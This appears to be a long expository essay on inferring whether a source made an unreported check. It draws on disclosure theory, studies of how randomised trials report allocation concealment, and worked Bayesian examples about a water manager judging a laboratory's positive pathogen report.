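Grice also describes several ways speakers fail to follow a maxim. They may quietly violate it, which is likely to mislead, as a laboratory would if it left a positive blank out of its report. They may openly opt out, as a company does when it tells customers that its procedures are confidential. They may also be unable to follow one maxim without breaking another, which happens often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. For instance, the clerk who types the report may not know whether the technicians ran a blank. He should not claim without evidence that they did, so he writes nothing, and his silence is not evidence of whether they ran one.

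### When silence should count as bad news

Grice's maxims assume that the speaker is trying to help. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when a source cares only about making a good impression, a hearer should, under certain conditions, treat its silence as bad news.

Suppose an inspector gives every laboratory a score from 1 to 5 for how well it controls contamination, and each score is equally common. A laboratory can print its score on its reports at no cost, but it cannot print a false score. Customers know that every laboratory has a score, and each laboratory wants customers to think as well of it as possible.

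If no laboratory printed its score, customers would expect the average, which is 3. Laboratories with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by printing theirs. Once they do, customers can work out that a missing score is a 1, a 2 or a 3, with an average of 2, so laboratories with a 3 gain by printing too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so laboratories with a 2 also print. Only laboratories with a 1 have nothing to gain by printing, so customers should assume that a missing score is a 1.

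The same reasoning takes only one step for a check that a laboratory either passed or did not. If laboratories could attach proof of a clean blank at no cost, and knew that customers wanted it, every laboratory with a clean blank would attach it. The manager could then conclude that her laboratory did not have a clean blank.

What a reader can infer from silence depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose printing a score is as bad for a laboratory as losing 1.25 points of its reputation. If laboratories with scores of 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent, customers who see no score expect a 2. A laboratory with a 3 would end up with only 1.75 if it printed its score, which is less than 2, so it prefers to stay silent. Silence then means a score of 3 or less.

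Or suppose that printing is free, but half the laboratories at each score have to use an official form with no space for the score, and customers cannot tell which ones. Laboratories with a choice will print a 3, 4 or 5 and leave out a 1 or 2. The laboratories whose reports show no score then average about 2.6, only a little below the 3 that customers would expect from a laboratory picked at random, and some of them have a 5.

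Scientific reports often fail to meet these conditions. Journals limit the length of papers, so describing a check leaves less room for other material. Readers usually can't verify the description either, because few of them see the laboratory's records. A careless laboratory can therefore write that its blanks were clean as easily as a careful one can, though it would risk disgrace if anyone compared the claim with its records.

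Authors may also leave out a check because they don't know that readers want to hear about it. The Swiss researchers who thought it unnecessary to report their measures against bias were probably not hiding anything. Authors also gain little by describing their checks if readers believe them anyway, as the Swiss officials seem to have done.

The conditions hold better for some other things the manager might look for in a laboratory's report. Accreditation is easy to verify, and an accredited laboratory can print the accrediting body's logo with almost no effort. A missing logo is therefore a much worse sign than a missing sentence about a blank.

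### Whether people are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the disclosure argument in a game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and had to either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

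Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have revealed every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they heard nothing.

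This explains how silence can persist even when disclosure is free. If receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. An article on VoxEU, a website about economic research, recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

The water manager is unlikely to get the feedback that helped these players. If she closes the reservoir because of a false positive, she may never learn that there was no blank. However, every sender in the game knew the number and could reveal it at no cost, so silence was always a choice. The experiment shows that people trust silence too much when they have good reason to be suspicious, but not how often scientists who don't mention a check have skipped it. Finding that out requires comparing published papers with other evidence of what the researchers did.

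### Cancer trials with better methods than their papers described

Most of these comparisons concern randomised trials. For random assignment to work, the doctor who enrols patients must not be able to learn which treatment the next one will receive. Otherwise he could delay enrolling a frail patient until the next assignment is the treatment he trusts more, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Keeping the next assignment secret is called allocation concealment. Authors often don't mention it in their papers. *Quality of Reporting of Modern Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical Oncology* found that it was adequately described in 51% of 357 cancer trials.

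In *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (2004), Soares, Daniels and colleagues studied the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network that runs cancer trials at more than 260 institutions in the United States and Canada. They examined all 56 large late-stage (phase III) trials that the group had finished and published since 1968. They compared the 58 resulting papers with the trials' protocols, the plans researchers write beforehand. The group's statistical office then verified the data.

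All 56 trials had adequate concealment because a central office assigned the treatments. Only 24 of the 58 papers, or 41%, reported this (the study's abstract gives 42%). The table also covers sample size calculations and intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped the treatment.

| Precaution | Papers that reported it | Papers whose trial took it | Papers that omitted it although the trial took it |
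|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allocation concealment | 24 of 58 | 58 of 58 | 34 of 34 |
| Sample size calculation | 9 of 58 | 44 of 58 | 35 of 49 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 of 58 | 48 of 58 | 8 of 18 |

The last column was calculated by subtraction, assuming that each trial took the precautions its paper reported. A reader who took silence about concealment as a sign of bad methods would have been wrong about all 34 papers. The same assumption about intention-to-treat analysis would have been right for 10 papers out of 18. So silence can mean different things even in reports from one group, probably because the central office handled treatment assignment for every trial, while each team decided how to analyse its own data.

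The evidence is also better for some precautions than for others. The protocols confirm the central assignment of treatments, which is hard to skip because the doctor has to get each assignment from the office. Soares and colleagues at first found intention-to-treat analysis in only 40 trials, then raised the number to 48 after the statistical office checked their data. The evidence for all eight unreported cases therefore comes entirely from the group whose methods were in question, and two of the researchers on the study worked in that office.

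Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials*, extended the comparison to 429 phase III trials by eight groups sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. They also found that the methods were good but poorly reported. They assessed the trials' "actual quality" from protocols as well as papers, so their assessment partly reflects what the trial researchers planned, which they may not have fully carried out.

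These groups are unusual. The Radiation Therapy Oncology Group's own members, its statisticians and the National Cancer Institute all review a protocol before a trial begins. Soares and colleagues warn that the group's trials may not be representative. Handoll (2004), in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, a letter about their study, likewise warns in a heading that trial methods are not good in all disciplines. She writes that one would expect well-designed trials from such an "established, motivated, and informed group". A reader can safely assume that a trial from a group like this concealed allocation, but it would be a mistake to assume this about a trial from an unknown hospital.

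### Trials that were randomised only in name

Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, found the opposite pattern. They searched a Chinese database for trials on 20 common diseases, published between 1994 and mid-2005, whose authors claimed to have assigned patients at random. Most of the reports did not describe the randomisation adequately, so the researchers telephoned the authors to ask how they had done it.

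The search produced 3,137 papers. The team excluded 83 because their authors had published several versions in different journals, which left 3,054. The team could not reach the authors for 735 papers, and authors refused to answer questions about another 84. Of the remaining 2,235 trials, only 207 had used an acceptable method of randomisation. That is 9.3% of the trials whose authors gave interviews, or 6.8% of all 3,054 if every trial without an interview is counted as not properly randomised. Wu and colleagues report both percentages but attach each to the wrong total.

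The disclosure argument does not explain most of these cases, because it assumes that sources know how good their methods are. In 1,913 of the interviews, the authors did not fully understand what randomisation requires and sincerely claimed a method they had not used. In another 115, they understood it and called their trials randomised anyway. The manager could meet the same problem as in the first group if a technician told her he had run a blank and meant only that he had put clean water in the PCR machine.

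The rate of proper randomisation was 18.7% at university-affiliated hospitals, 11.8% at other large hospitals and 1.3% at smaller ones, again counting the missing interviews as failures. Yet every trial of a drug awaiting approval was properly randomised. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese drug regulator, which had to approve such trials in advance and accepted only those whose design followed its guidelines. Supervision by someone who could stop the trial seems to have made more difference than the hospital's prestige.

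The study may be somewhat too harsh. It rejected coin tosses made in front of the patient, although a fair coin is random. The interviewers were medical students, and some of the investigators may not have known the details of their own trials. The sample is also old, and the rate was rising during the period. But few people would falsely admit to a bad method, and even large corrections would leave most of these trials without proper randomisation.

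It is therefore worth separating papers that only use the word "random" from papers that explain the procedure. *Methodological Reporting of Randomized Trials in Five Leading Chinese Nursing Journals* covers papers up to June 2012. The word "random" appeared in 5,519 of them, but only 680 met the review's criteria for details of randomisation.

### Danish trials and the problem with asking researchers

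Most trials come from settings between a closely supervised cancer network and a small hospital where nobody understands randomisation. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (Pildal, Chan and colleagues, 2005) examined a broader group of 102 published trials whose protocols two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995.

By strict criteria, the papers on 96 of the trials were unclear about allocation concealment. The protocols described adequate concealment for only 15 of these trials and an inadequate method for one, and were also unclear for the other 80. By looser criteria, which accepted any sealed envelope, the papers were unclear for 83 trials, and the protocols showed adequate concealment for 33 of them.

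Three earlier teams had asked investigators directly. Pildal and colleagues report that Hill's team sent questionnaires, while teams led by Devereaux and Liberati used telephone interviews. The table compares their results for trials whose papers were unclear about concealment.

| Study | Trials with unclear papers | Adequate concealment | Where the information came from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Devereaux | 56 | 96% | Telephone interviews |
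| Hill | 32 | 78% | Questionnaires |
| Liberati | 47 | 23% | Telephone interviews |
| Pildal and colleagues, loose criteria | 83 | 40% | Protocols |
| Pildal and colleagues, strict criteria | 96 | 16% | Protocols |

Some of the variation comes from differences in the trials, as those in Devereaux's study had appeared in more prominent journals than the Danish ones. Some comes from the definition of adequate concealment. Changing that definition raised the Danish figure from 16% to 40% for the same trials.

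Investigators may also make their methods sound better than they were. Two other surveys asked researchers whether their trials had measured outcomes that they never published. In one, 42 of 49 said no although their protocols showed otherwise, and in the other, 28 of 35 did the same. Pildal and colleagues suspect that researchers are even less willing to admit that they failed to conceal allocation, because there is no excuse for it.

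Protocols can also omit precautions that researchers took. In 39 of the Danish trials, neither the protocol nor the paper gave any information about concealment. *Worldwide trends in volume and quality of published protocols* covers later protocols that researchers chose to publish, and only 55% of those from mid-2008 to 2011 described adequate concealment. So the true rate of adequate concealment in the Danish trials could be well above what their protocols show, but nothing in the records suggests that it was close to 100%.

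### How Cochrane reviewers score missing information

People who write systematic reviews routinely deal with reports that don't mention a check. They collect all the trials of a treatment and judge how far to trust each one, usually from the published papers. Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews of health care, introduced a standard tool for this in 2008. Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or, if the paper doesn't give enough information, "unclear". They do this for several points, including how the researchers generated the random sequence and whether they concealed it. The 2019 version of the tool uses "some concerns" as its middle rating, and a trial with no information about concealment normally gets that rating or a worse one.

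*Meta-analysis of clinical efficacy of electroacupuncture versus conventional treatment* covers 21 trials, all described as randomized. Eleven of the papers did not explain the method of randomization, so the reviewers rated those trials as "unknown risk". They gave all 21 trials the same rating for concealment, because none of the papers described it. Two trials had used coin tosses, which the reviewers rated as low risk, although Wu's team had rejected coin tosses made in front of the patient. In *Exploring the role of Chinese herbal medicine in the long-term management*, none of the trial reports described a specific method of concealment either.

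Rating a trial "unclear" is sensible if the reviewer knows only what is in the paper, but it gives the same score to trials that deserve very different amounts of trust. A radiotherapy trial from the group that Soares's team studied would be rated unclear if its report had not mentioned the central office. So would a trial from a small hospital where doctors chose each patient's treatment themselves, if its report did not say so. A reviewer who knows where the trials came from has good reason to treat them differently, and could check her guess by reading the protocols or contacting the researchers, as Soares and colleagues recommend.

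### Whether silent trials report larger effects

Researchers can also test whether silence matters by comparing trial results. If trials with no mention of concealment were all properly concealed, they should show about the same effects as other trials of the same treatments. Meta-epidemiological studies make this comparison across many reviews.

Trials often measure a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 means that the treatment helped. Pildal and colleagues report that, in the surveys available in 2005, trials with unclear or inadequate allocation concealment exaggerated the effect by 20% to 30% on average. For example, if trials with adequate concealment found an odds ratio of 0.80, a 25% exaggeration would turn it into 0.60. Many treatments have effects smaller than this exaggeration.

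The best known of these surveys, *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (Schulz and colleagues, 1995), covered 250 trials. Compared with trials that reported adequate concealment, trials with an inadequate method exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, and trials with an unclear description exaggerated it by 30%. One would expect an intermediate figure like this if the unclear trials were a mixture of good and bad ones. BRANDO, a much larger 2012 study that combined data from earlier surveys, found an average exaggeration of only 7% for inadequate or unclear concealment. The bias was larger for outcomes that depend on someone's judgement, such as pain.

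An average for all the silent trials may hide a large bias in some of them. If two-fifths of them had proper concealment and no bias, as the looser Danish figure would suggest, then an average exaggeration of 24% means the other three-fifths exaggerated the effect by about 40%. Pildal and colleagues make this point without the numbers. They also caution that bad concealment may not be the whole cause, because authors who describe their methods poorly may have been careless in other ways.

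The American cancer trials provide some support for that caution. Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues found, in *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, that trials with poorly reported concealment exaggerated the effect on survival by 6%. When they judged the trials by the methods actually used, they found no significant association between quality and effect. They conclude that people who judge quality from published reports alone can be misled about how much it matters.

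This is a fair warning, but it does not show that poor concealment is harmless. If almost all the trials were well concealed, there were too few poorly concealed ones to reveal an effect. The 6% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 12%. Mhaskar and colleagues also report that poorly described blinding inflated the effect by 24%. But the ratios behind the 6% and 24% figures, 0.94 and 1.24, lie on opposite sides of 1, so they cannot both mean exaggeration unless the researchers calculated them differently. The blinding figure needs more explanation before anyone relies on it.

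### Choosing a reading for the source

A reader can assume that a source made a check without mentioning it if the check would have been hard to skip. The cancer network's doctors, for example, had to go through a central office, and Chinese drug companies needed a regulator's approval. If the water laboratory's inspectors reject any batch without a blank from the extraction stage, the manager can reasonably assume that the laboratory ran one. The laboratory's general reputation is a weaker reason, since even at Chinese university hospitals most trials that claimed to be randomised were not.

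When nobody enforces a check and many people in the field misunderstand it, a reader should assume that the check was not done, even if the source mentions it without describing it. The reader doesn't need to suspect anyone of lying, because most of the researchers Wu studied were mistaken about what they had done.

Silence is more suspicious when the source is selling something, knows that customers want the information, and could easily prove it. If a company advertises a rapid test for the pathogen but gives no figure for false positives, it probably either didn't measure them or didn't like the result. The same applies when a source answers only part of a direct question, as Bo did.

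Most published research falls between these cases, and for Danish trials in the 1990s neither trust nor suspicion would always have been right. A reader should not count an unmentioned check in the result's favour or treat the omission as proof of bad work.

The rest of the report can also help the manager judge whether the laboratory ran a blank at the extraction stage. If the laboratory sends her a single line with the result, she can infer very little from the omission, because it left out everything else too. But if it sends two pages on its controls, including clean water added at the PCR stage, it evidently thinks blanks are worth reporting. If those pages do not mention an extraction blank, the laboratory probably did not run one.

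## Calculating how far to believe the report

The water manager may conclude from clues like these that the laboratory probably ran a blank at the extraction stage. But "probably" could mean 60% or 95%, and whether she should shut off the water may depend on which. She can calculate how much the difference matters with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

### One report and one unmentioned blank

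The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To revise them, the manager multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is in each case:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (probability of the report if the pathogen is there ÷ probability of the report if it is not)

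The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one in five reservoirs like hers holds the pathogen. Before the report, the probability that hers does is 0.2, and the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the pathogen is there, the laboratory reports it with probability 0.8, whether or not it runs a blank. If the water is clean, the probability that the laboratory still reports the pathogen is 0.3 without a blank and 0.03 with one. The risk with a blank is not zero because a blank does not reveal errors such as swapped bottles.

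If the manager knew the laboratory had run a blank, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.03, or about 26.7. The odds would rise to 6.67, which is a probability of 0.87. If she knew it had not run one, the ratio would be only 2.67 and the probability 0.40.

She knows neither, so let c be the probability that the laboratory ran the blank. The probability of a positive report from clean water is then 0.03c + 0.3(1 − c), or 0.3 − 0.27c. Putting this into Bayes' rule and turning the odds back into a probability gives

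probability of the pathogen after the report = 0.2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.27c)

| Probability that the laboratory ran the blank (c) | Probability of a positive report from clean water | Odds of the pathogen after the report | Probability of the pathogen after the report |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.030 | 6.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 3.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

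A small doubt about a careful laboratory lowers the manager's belief more than the same doubt about a careless one. Her belief drops by nine percentage points when c falls from 1 to 0.9, but by only two when c falls from 0.1 to 0.

If laboratories test 10,000 reservoirs, of which 8,000 are clean, and run a blank nine times out of ten, then 7,200 of the clean reservoirs get a test with a blank and 800 get a test without one. The tests with a blank produce 216 false alarms, and those without produce 240. The tenth of tests run without a blank therefore causes more than half of the false alarms.

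### What the result shows about the laboratory

At c = 0.9, the manager should believe the report to degree 0.78. She should believe it to degree 0.87 if the laboratory ran the blank and 0.40 if it did not, but the shortcut of averaging these two figures with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.82, which is too high.

The shortcut goes wrong because a positive report is evidence about whether the laboratory ran a blank. A laboratory that runs a blank reports the pathogen in 18.4% of samples, counting true and false positives together. A laboratory that doesn't run one reports it in 40%, so laboratories that skip the blank produce more than their share of positive reports. Among the 10,000 reservoirs there are 2,056 positive reports, and 1,656 of them come from tests with a blank. The positive report therefore lowers the probability that this laboratory ran a blank from 0.90 to 0.81. The probability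 that a positive report is correct is 0.87 with a blank and 0.40 without one. If the manager weights these by 0.81 and 0.19, she gets a 0.78 probability that this report is correct.

The more surprising a result is, the more reason there is to doubt both the result and the care of the laboratory that reported it. If only one reservoir in a hundred held the pathogen, a positive report would lower the probability that the laboratory had run a blank from 0.90 to 0.53, and the probability that the pathogen was there would be only 0.12.

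### A second laboratory

Suppose the manager thinks there is only an even chance that the laboratory ran a blank. After reading its report, she puts the probability that the pathogen is present at 0.55, so she sends water to a second laboratory, which she knows just as little about. It also reports the pathogen. How much more confident this should make her depends on whether the two laboratories are likely to have both skipped the blank.

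If the two sources decide independently whether to run blanks, and their other errors are also independent, she can multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of 4.85 once for each report. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 5.88, which is a probability of 0.85.

But both laboratories may follow the same practice, perhaps because they learned it from the same manual. Then it is equally likely that both ran blanks or that neither did. The probability of two false alarms from clean water is 0.03 × 0.03 if both ran blanks and 0.3 × 0.3 if neither did. The average is 0.045, compared with 0.027 when the practices were independent. The probability that the pathogen is present is now 0.78.

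Sharing materials is worse than sharing a practice. Suppose that laboratories without blanks raise false alarms only because of contaminated kits, and that these two bought their kits from the same batch. If neither runs blanks, either both will report the pathogen in clean water or neither will. The second positive report then lowers the manager's belief slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, because the second laboratory is a little more likely to agree with the first if the water is clean. If the first report was a false alarm, the kits are probably to blame, and the second laboratory would also report the pathogen about 91% of the time, compared with 80% if the pathogen is there.

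Repeating a result without checking it adds no evidence that the result is right. A newspaper that does this would have printed the first laboratory's result whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the manager's belief stays at 0.55, however many newspapers print it.

### Sources that are either accurate or random

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) work out a more general form of this reasoning in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. In their model, a source is either perfectly accurate or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the facts, and the hearer does not know which. The source reports on a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself, just as a PCR test detects DNA when the manager wants to know about living cells.

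In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, the source is equally likely to be accurate or random, and a random source gives a positive report half the time. The consequence that the source reports on holds with probability 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.625.

Bovens and Hartmann then ask whether a second positive report is worth more from the same instrument or from an independent one. The independent one is usually better, but the same instrument is better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than one half, where a is the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report and r is the probability that an instrument is accurate. For example, let a and r both be 0.2, and let the consequence hold with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is not. Two positive reports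 from one instrument then raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. A randomiser would give two positive reports in a row only once in 25 attempts, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is not a randomiser.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. He imagines computing the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment rates across several countries, as evidence that long-lasting benefits cause unemployment in France. The correlation may be misleading, perhaps because something else affects both. Entering the same command again will produce the same number without making it better evidence about France.

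Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias towards one answer. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and an independent source is always better. This model is much closer to the manager's problem, because a laboratory that retests the same water with the same contaminated kit will probably make the same mistake again.

Sources can also be partly independent, as when two laboratories share a supplier but not a building. Claveau models this case and finds that more independence usually strengthens the evidence but occasionally weakens it. He also finds that a second positive report can count against the hypothesis, as it did with the shared kits. In his model, more independence can weaken the evidence only if the hearer initially puts the probability that each source is reliable below about 0.18. Few people would base a decision on sources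 they trusted so little, so looking for independent evidence remains good advice.

Bovens and Hartmann concede that the choice between a perfect source and a randomiser is "somewhat implausible". The laboratory that runs no blank is neither, since it reports the pathogen more often when the pathogen is present. But some of their findings do not depend on sources being randomisers. Madsen and co-authors note that Bovens and Hartmann's approach predicts a U-shaped change in trust when sources report something unlikely. The same pattern appears with the manager's two independent laboratories. The first positive report lowers the probability that the first laboratory ran a blank from 0.50 to 0.32, and the second laboratory's agreement raises it to 0.44.

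Agreement between independent reports can be more convincing when what they report was less probable to begin with. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses such reports as "too odd not to be true". Suppose that two independent laboratories each name the strain of a microbe, and that each has an even chance of being accurate and otherwise picks a strain at random. If there are only two possible strains, equally common, their agreement makes the named strain 90% likely. If there are a hundred equally common strains, it makes the named strain 99% likely, because two laboratories that were guessing would hardly ever pick the same one. But two laboratories with the same contaminated kits could easily name the same strain, and a hearer who overlooked this would be most impressed by agreement that the contamination had caused.

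### Results that pass through several people

So far the manager has received exactly what the laboratory meant to send. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, studies what happens when messages go wrong. In his model, each researcher collects data on one question, such as whether a pill works, and relies on others for answers to the rest. Researchers can talk only to their neighbours in a network.

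He compares six rules for deciding whom to believe. In three of them, a researcher believes a single neighbour, who is either chosen at random, an expert on the question, or the one with the shortest chain of contacts to an expert. In the other three, she follows the majority of such neighbours. If she is meant to follow expert neighbours but has none, she falls back on her other neighbours.

If nobody misunderstands anybody, four of the six rules eventually lead everyone to the truth. The exceptions are following the majority of all neighbours and following the majority of expert neighbours, because a close group with no expert contacts can then keep confirming its own mistake. Mayo-Wilson also simulated about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 researchers and found that, except on the easiest questions, the four successful rules took about equally long. The researchers spent most of that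 time discovering the answer and very little spreading it. Even believing a random neighbour worked, which may support the non-reductionist view.

When there is a fixed chance of misunderstanding, nobody who remembers only a limited number of past conversations can be sure of settling on the truth for good, but some rules lead to fewer false beliefs than others. Believing a random neighbour did worst, believing an expert did better, and believing whoever was closest to an expert did better still. The best rule was to follow the majority of the neighbours closest to an expert.

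Specialists made discoveries faster in networks where they talked mainly to each other, because they could pool their data. False beliefs were also more common in these networks, because news reached outsiders through longer chains.

A small chance of error each time a result is passed on can matter as much as a missing check. Suppose the laboratory definitely ran its blank, but its positive or negative result reaches the manager through three people, each with a 1% chance of reversing it. After a positive report, her belief should be 0.77 instead of 0.87. A 10% chance that the laboratory ran no blank would lower her belief by about as much. Reading the original report would avoid the loss from relaying errors.

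Mayo-Wilson's results do not show that hearers can ignore how a source works, because he assumes that every expert's method eventually finds the truth in her own field. A laboratory that never runs blanks and always buys the same contaminated kits violates this assumption, and its errors will spread through the network as easily as other people's discoveries. In his model, researchers can share data only with neighbours who study the same question. Everyone else hears only their answers, so an outsider cannot ask an expert what she checked.

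### When nobody knows c

The manager seldom has a good value for c. Comparisons of trial reports with other records suggest that it can vary widely. Among trials whose papers did not say whether allocation was concealed, the share that had concealed it ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the trials and the definition. If she picks 0.9 because it sounds reasonable, the formula will give her 0.78, which looks more precise than her guess justifies.

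For a single report, she can work with an average. If she thinks half of all laboratories always run blanks and half never do, she can use c = 0.5, just as she would if every laboratory ran them half the time. With two reports, the average is not enough, because she also needs to know whether the laboratories tend to make the same omissions.

If the manager cannot defend even an average, she can use a range and check whether her decision changes within it. Bovens and Hartmann suggest a similar approach for a doctor who will treat a patient only if the probability of a disease exceeds some critical value. That value depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly compared with failing to act when necessary. If a needless shutdown would be twice as bad as leaving contaminated water on until a repeat test, the manager should shut it off only if the pathogen is at least two-thirds likely. The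 table gives the critical value for this and two other actions, using invented judgements of how bad each mistake would be.

| Action | Harm of acting needlessly, compared with failing to act when needed | Probability of the pathogen that justifies acting | Values of c for which the report justifies acting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advise people to boil water | Half as bad | 0.33 | Any |
| Shut off the water | Twice as bad | 0.67 | 0.74 or more |
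| Drain the reservoir | Ten times as bad | 0.91 | None |

Suppose the manager can say only that c is between 0.5 and 0.9. For any c in that range, she should advise people to boil their water and should not drain the reservoir. Only the shutdown decision depends on the blank, so asking the laboratory about the blank could be worthwhile only for that decision.

A range for c does not help with errors that nobody has thought of. The figure of 0.03 is supposed to cover everything that can go wrong when the laboratory runs a blank, but whoever estimated it could include only the errors they knew about. In 2011, the physicists of the OPERA experiment announced that they had measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. According to Claveau, other scientists distrusted the measurement because they suspected a systematic error they could not yet identify. He thinks repeating the experiment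 with the same equipment would not have changed their minds. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could avoid a fault in OPERA's detector even if nobody had identified that fault. The official explanation, given later, was a fault of that kind.

The manager can make a rough allowance for unknown errors by raising the probability of a false alarm. If she adds 0.05, the probability that a positive report is correct falls from 0.87 to 0.71 when the laboratory certainly ran its blank, and c must be at least 0.93 to justify a shutdown. She can't calculate the 0.05 directly, although she might base it on how often later work has overturned similar results. But she can calculate that with an allowance of more than 0.07, this report alone would not justify shutting off the water, even if the laboratory could prove that it ran the blank.

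## Asking for the checks and testing the source

### When an answer could change the decision

The water manager can telephone the laboratory and ask whether it ran the blank. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that she thinks there is an even chance it did, so the positive report leaves her 55% sure the pathogen is present. Learning that the laboratory ran the blank would raise this to 87%, and learning that it did not would lower it to 40%. The answer can change her decision about an action only if the probability needed to justify that action lies between those two values. Of the three actions she is considering, only shutting off the water, which requires a probability of 67%, falls in that range. She would leave the water on at 55%, but shut it off if the laboratory truthfully said it had run the blank.

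Her belief after asking will average 0.55, the same as before she asks. If laboratories test 10,000 reservoirs and run a blank half the time, they send out 2,920 positive reports, of which 920 come from tests with a blank. She therefore has a 0.32 chance of hearing yes, which would raise her belief to 0.87, and a 0.68 chance of hearing no, which would lower it to 0.40. The average is 0.32 × 0.87 + 0.68 × 0.40 = 0.55. The same holds for any question, because if she expected the answer to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. Asking helps her because she can act differently depending on the answer.

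In the table, leaving contaminated water on until a repeat test has a harm of 1, and a needless shutdown has a harm of 2.

| What the manager knows | Chance of learning this if she asks | Probability of the pathogen | Better action | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| The laboratory ran the blank | 0.32 | 0.87 | Shut off the water | 0.26 |
| The laboratory did not run it | 0.68 | 0.40 | Leave it on | 0.40 |
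| Nothing, because she does not ask | – | 0.55 | Leave it on | 0.55 |

If she asks, the expected harm is 0.32 × 0.26 + 0.68 × 0.40, or about 0.36. The call reduces the expected harm by about 0.19, nearly a fifth of the harm of leaving contaminated water on.

These figures assume that the laboratory answers truthfully. Suppose instead that every laboratory that ran a blank says so, but some that ran none also say they did. If 35% of those that ran none do this, a yes raises the probability of the pathogen only to 0.67, and if more do, a yes no longer justifies a shutdown. The share could easily be higher. In one of the surveys that Pildal and colleagues described, 42 of 49 researchers denied leaving out outcomes although their protocols showed otherwise. If laboratories were equally reluctant to admit to a missing blank, a yes would raise the probability only from 0.55 to 0.56. A no would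 still be informative, since few laboratories would falsely say they had skipped a blank.

### Open questions

"Did you run a blank?" is a leading question, because it shows the technician which answer the manager wants. He can also honestly say yes if he ran one at the wrong stage. The manager will learn more by asking what could have produced this result from clean water, and how he ruled it out. If he brings up contaminated extraction kits himself, he at least knows about the problem. He may also mention an error she has never heard of.

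However, he may not mention the blank because he thinks it too ordinary, and she already had that difficulty with the written report. She can then ask at what stage he added the blank, what it read and whether he can send her the record. He is less likely to get these questions wrong by accident, and a lie would be easier to expose.

A technician who didn't make the check can still give a perfect answer by describing what the laboratory's manual requires. The manager should therefore ask what he did with her sample rather than what the usual procedure is.

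### Checklists

With a checklist, readers can ask the same questions of every source without having to think of them each time. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that a report of a randomised trial should cover. Authors should state who generated the random sequence and how, how they concealed the next assignment, and whether the people enrolling patients had access to the sequence. They should also state who was blinded, how they decided on the number of patients, and where readers can find the protocol and the analysis plan.

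When a journal requires authors to report every CONSORT item, an omission is easier to interpret. Authors who did not conceal the assignments have to admit it, lie or leave a visible gap. But CONSORT is a guideline for reporting. A paper can satisfy the item on concealment by accurately describing a bad method, and a reader still has to recognise that the method is bad. A careless author can also copy a suitable sentence from another paper. Because the checklist shows authors what they are expected to write, a good answer is weaker evidence that the work was done well.

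The Swiss application form and the ARRIVE guidelines suggest that a checklist does little if nobody enforces it. The improvement at the journal *Stroke* after it introduced a checklist is more encouraging, but this is a before-and-after comparison of one journal, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

It is harder to tell whether checklists change what researchers do. A strict journal could have made all the American radiotherapy papers mention allocation concealment without improving any trial, because all the trials already had it. Authors who first see a checklist when they write their paper can no longer conceal an assignment or run a blank. A regulator that reviews the design before the study starts, as China's did for new drugs, can step in early enough.

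### Consulting a second expert

If the laboratory's answers leave the manager unsure, she can show the report to another microbiologist. According to Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a second expert's agreement adds support if and only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this condition, as do newspapers that reprint a laboratory's result without checking it.

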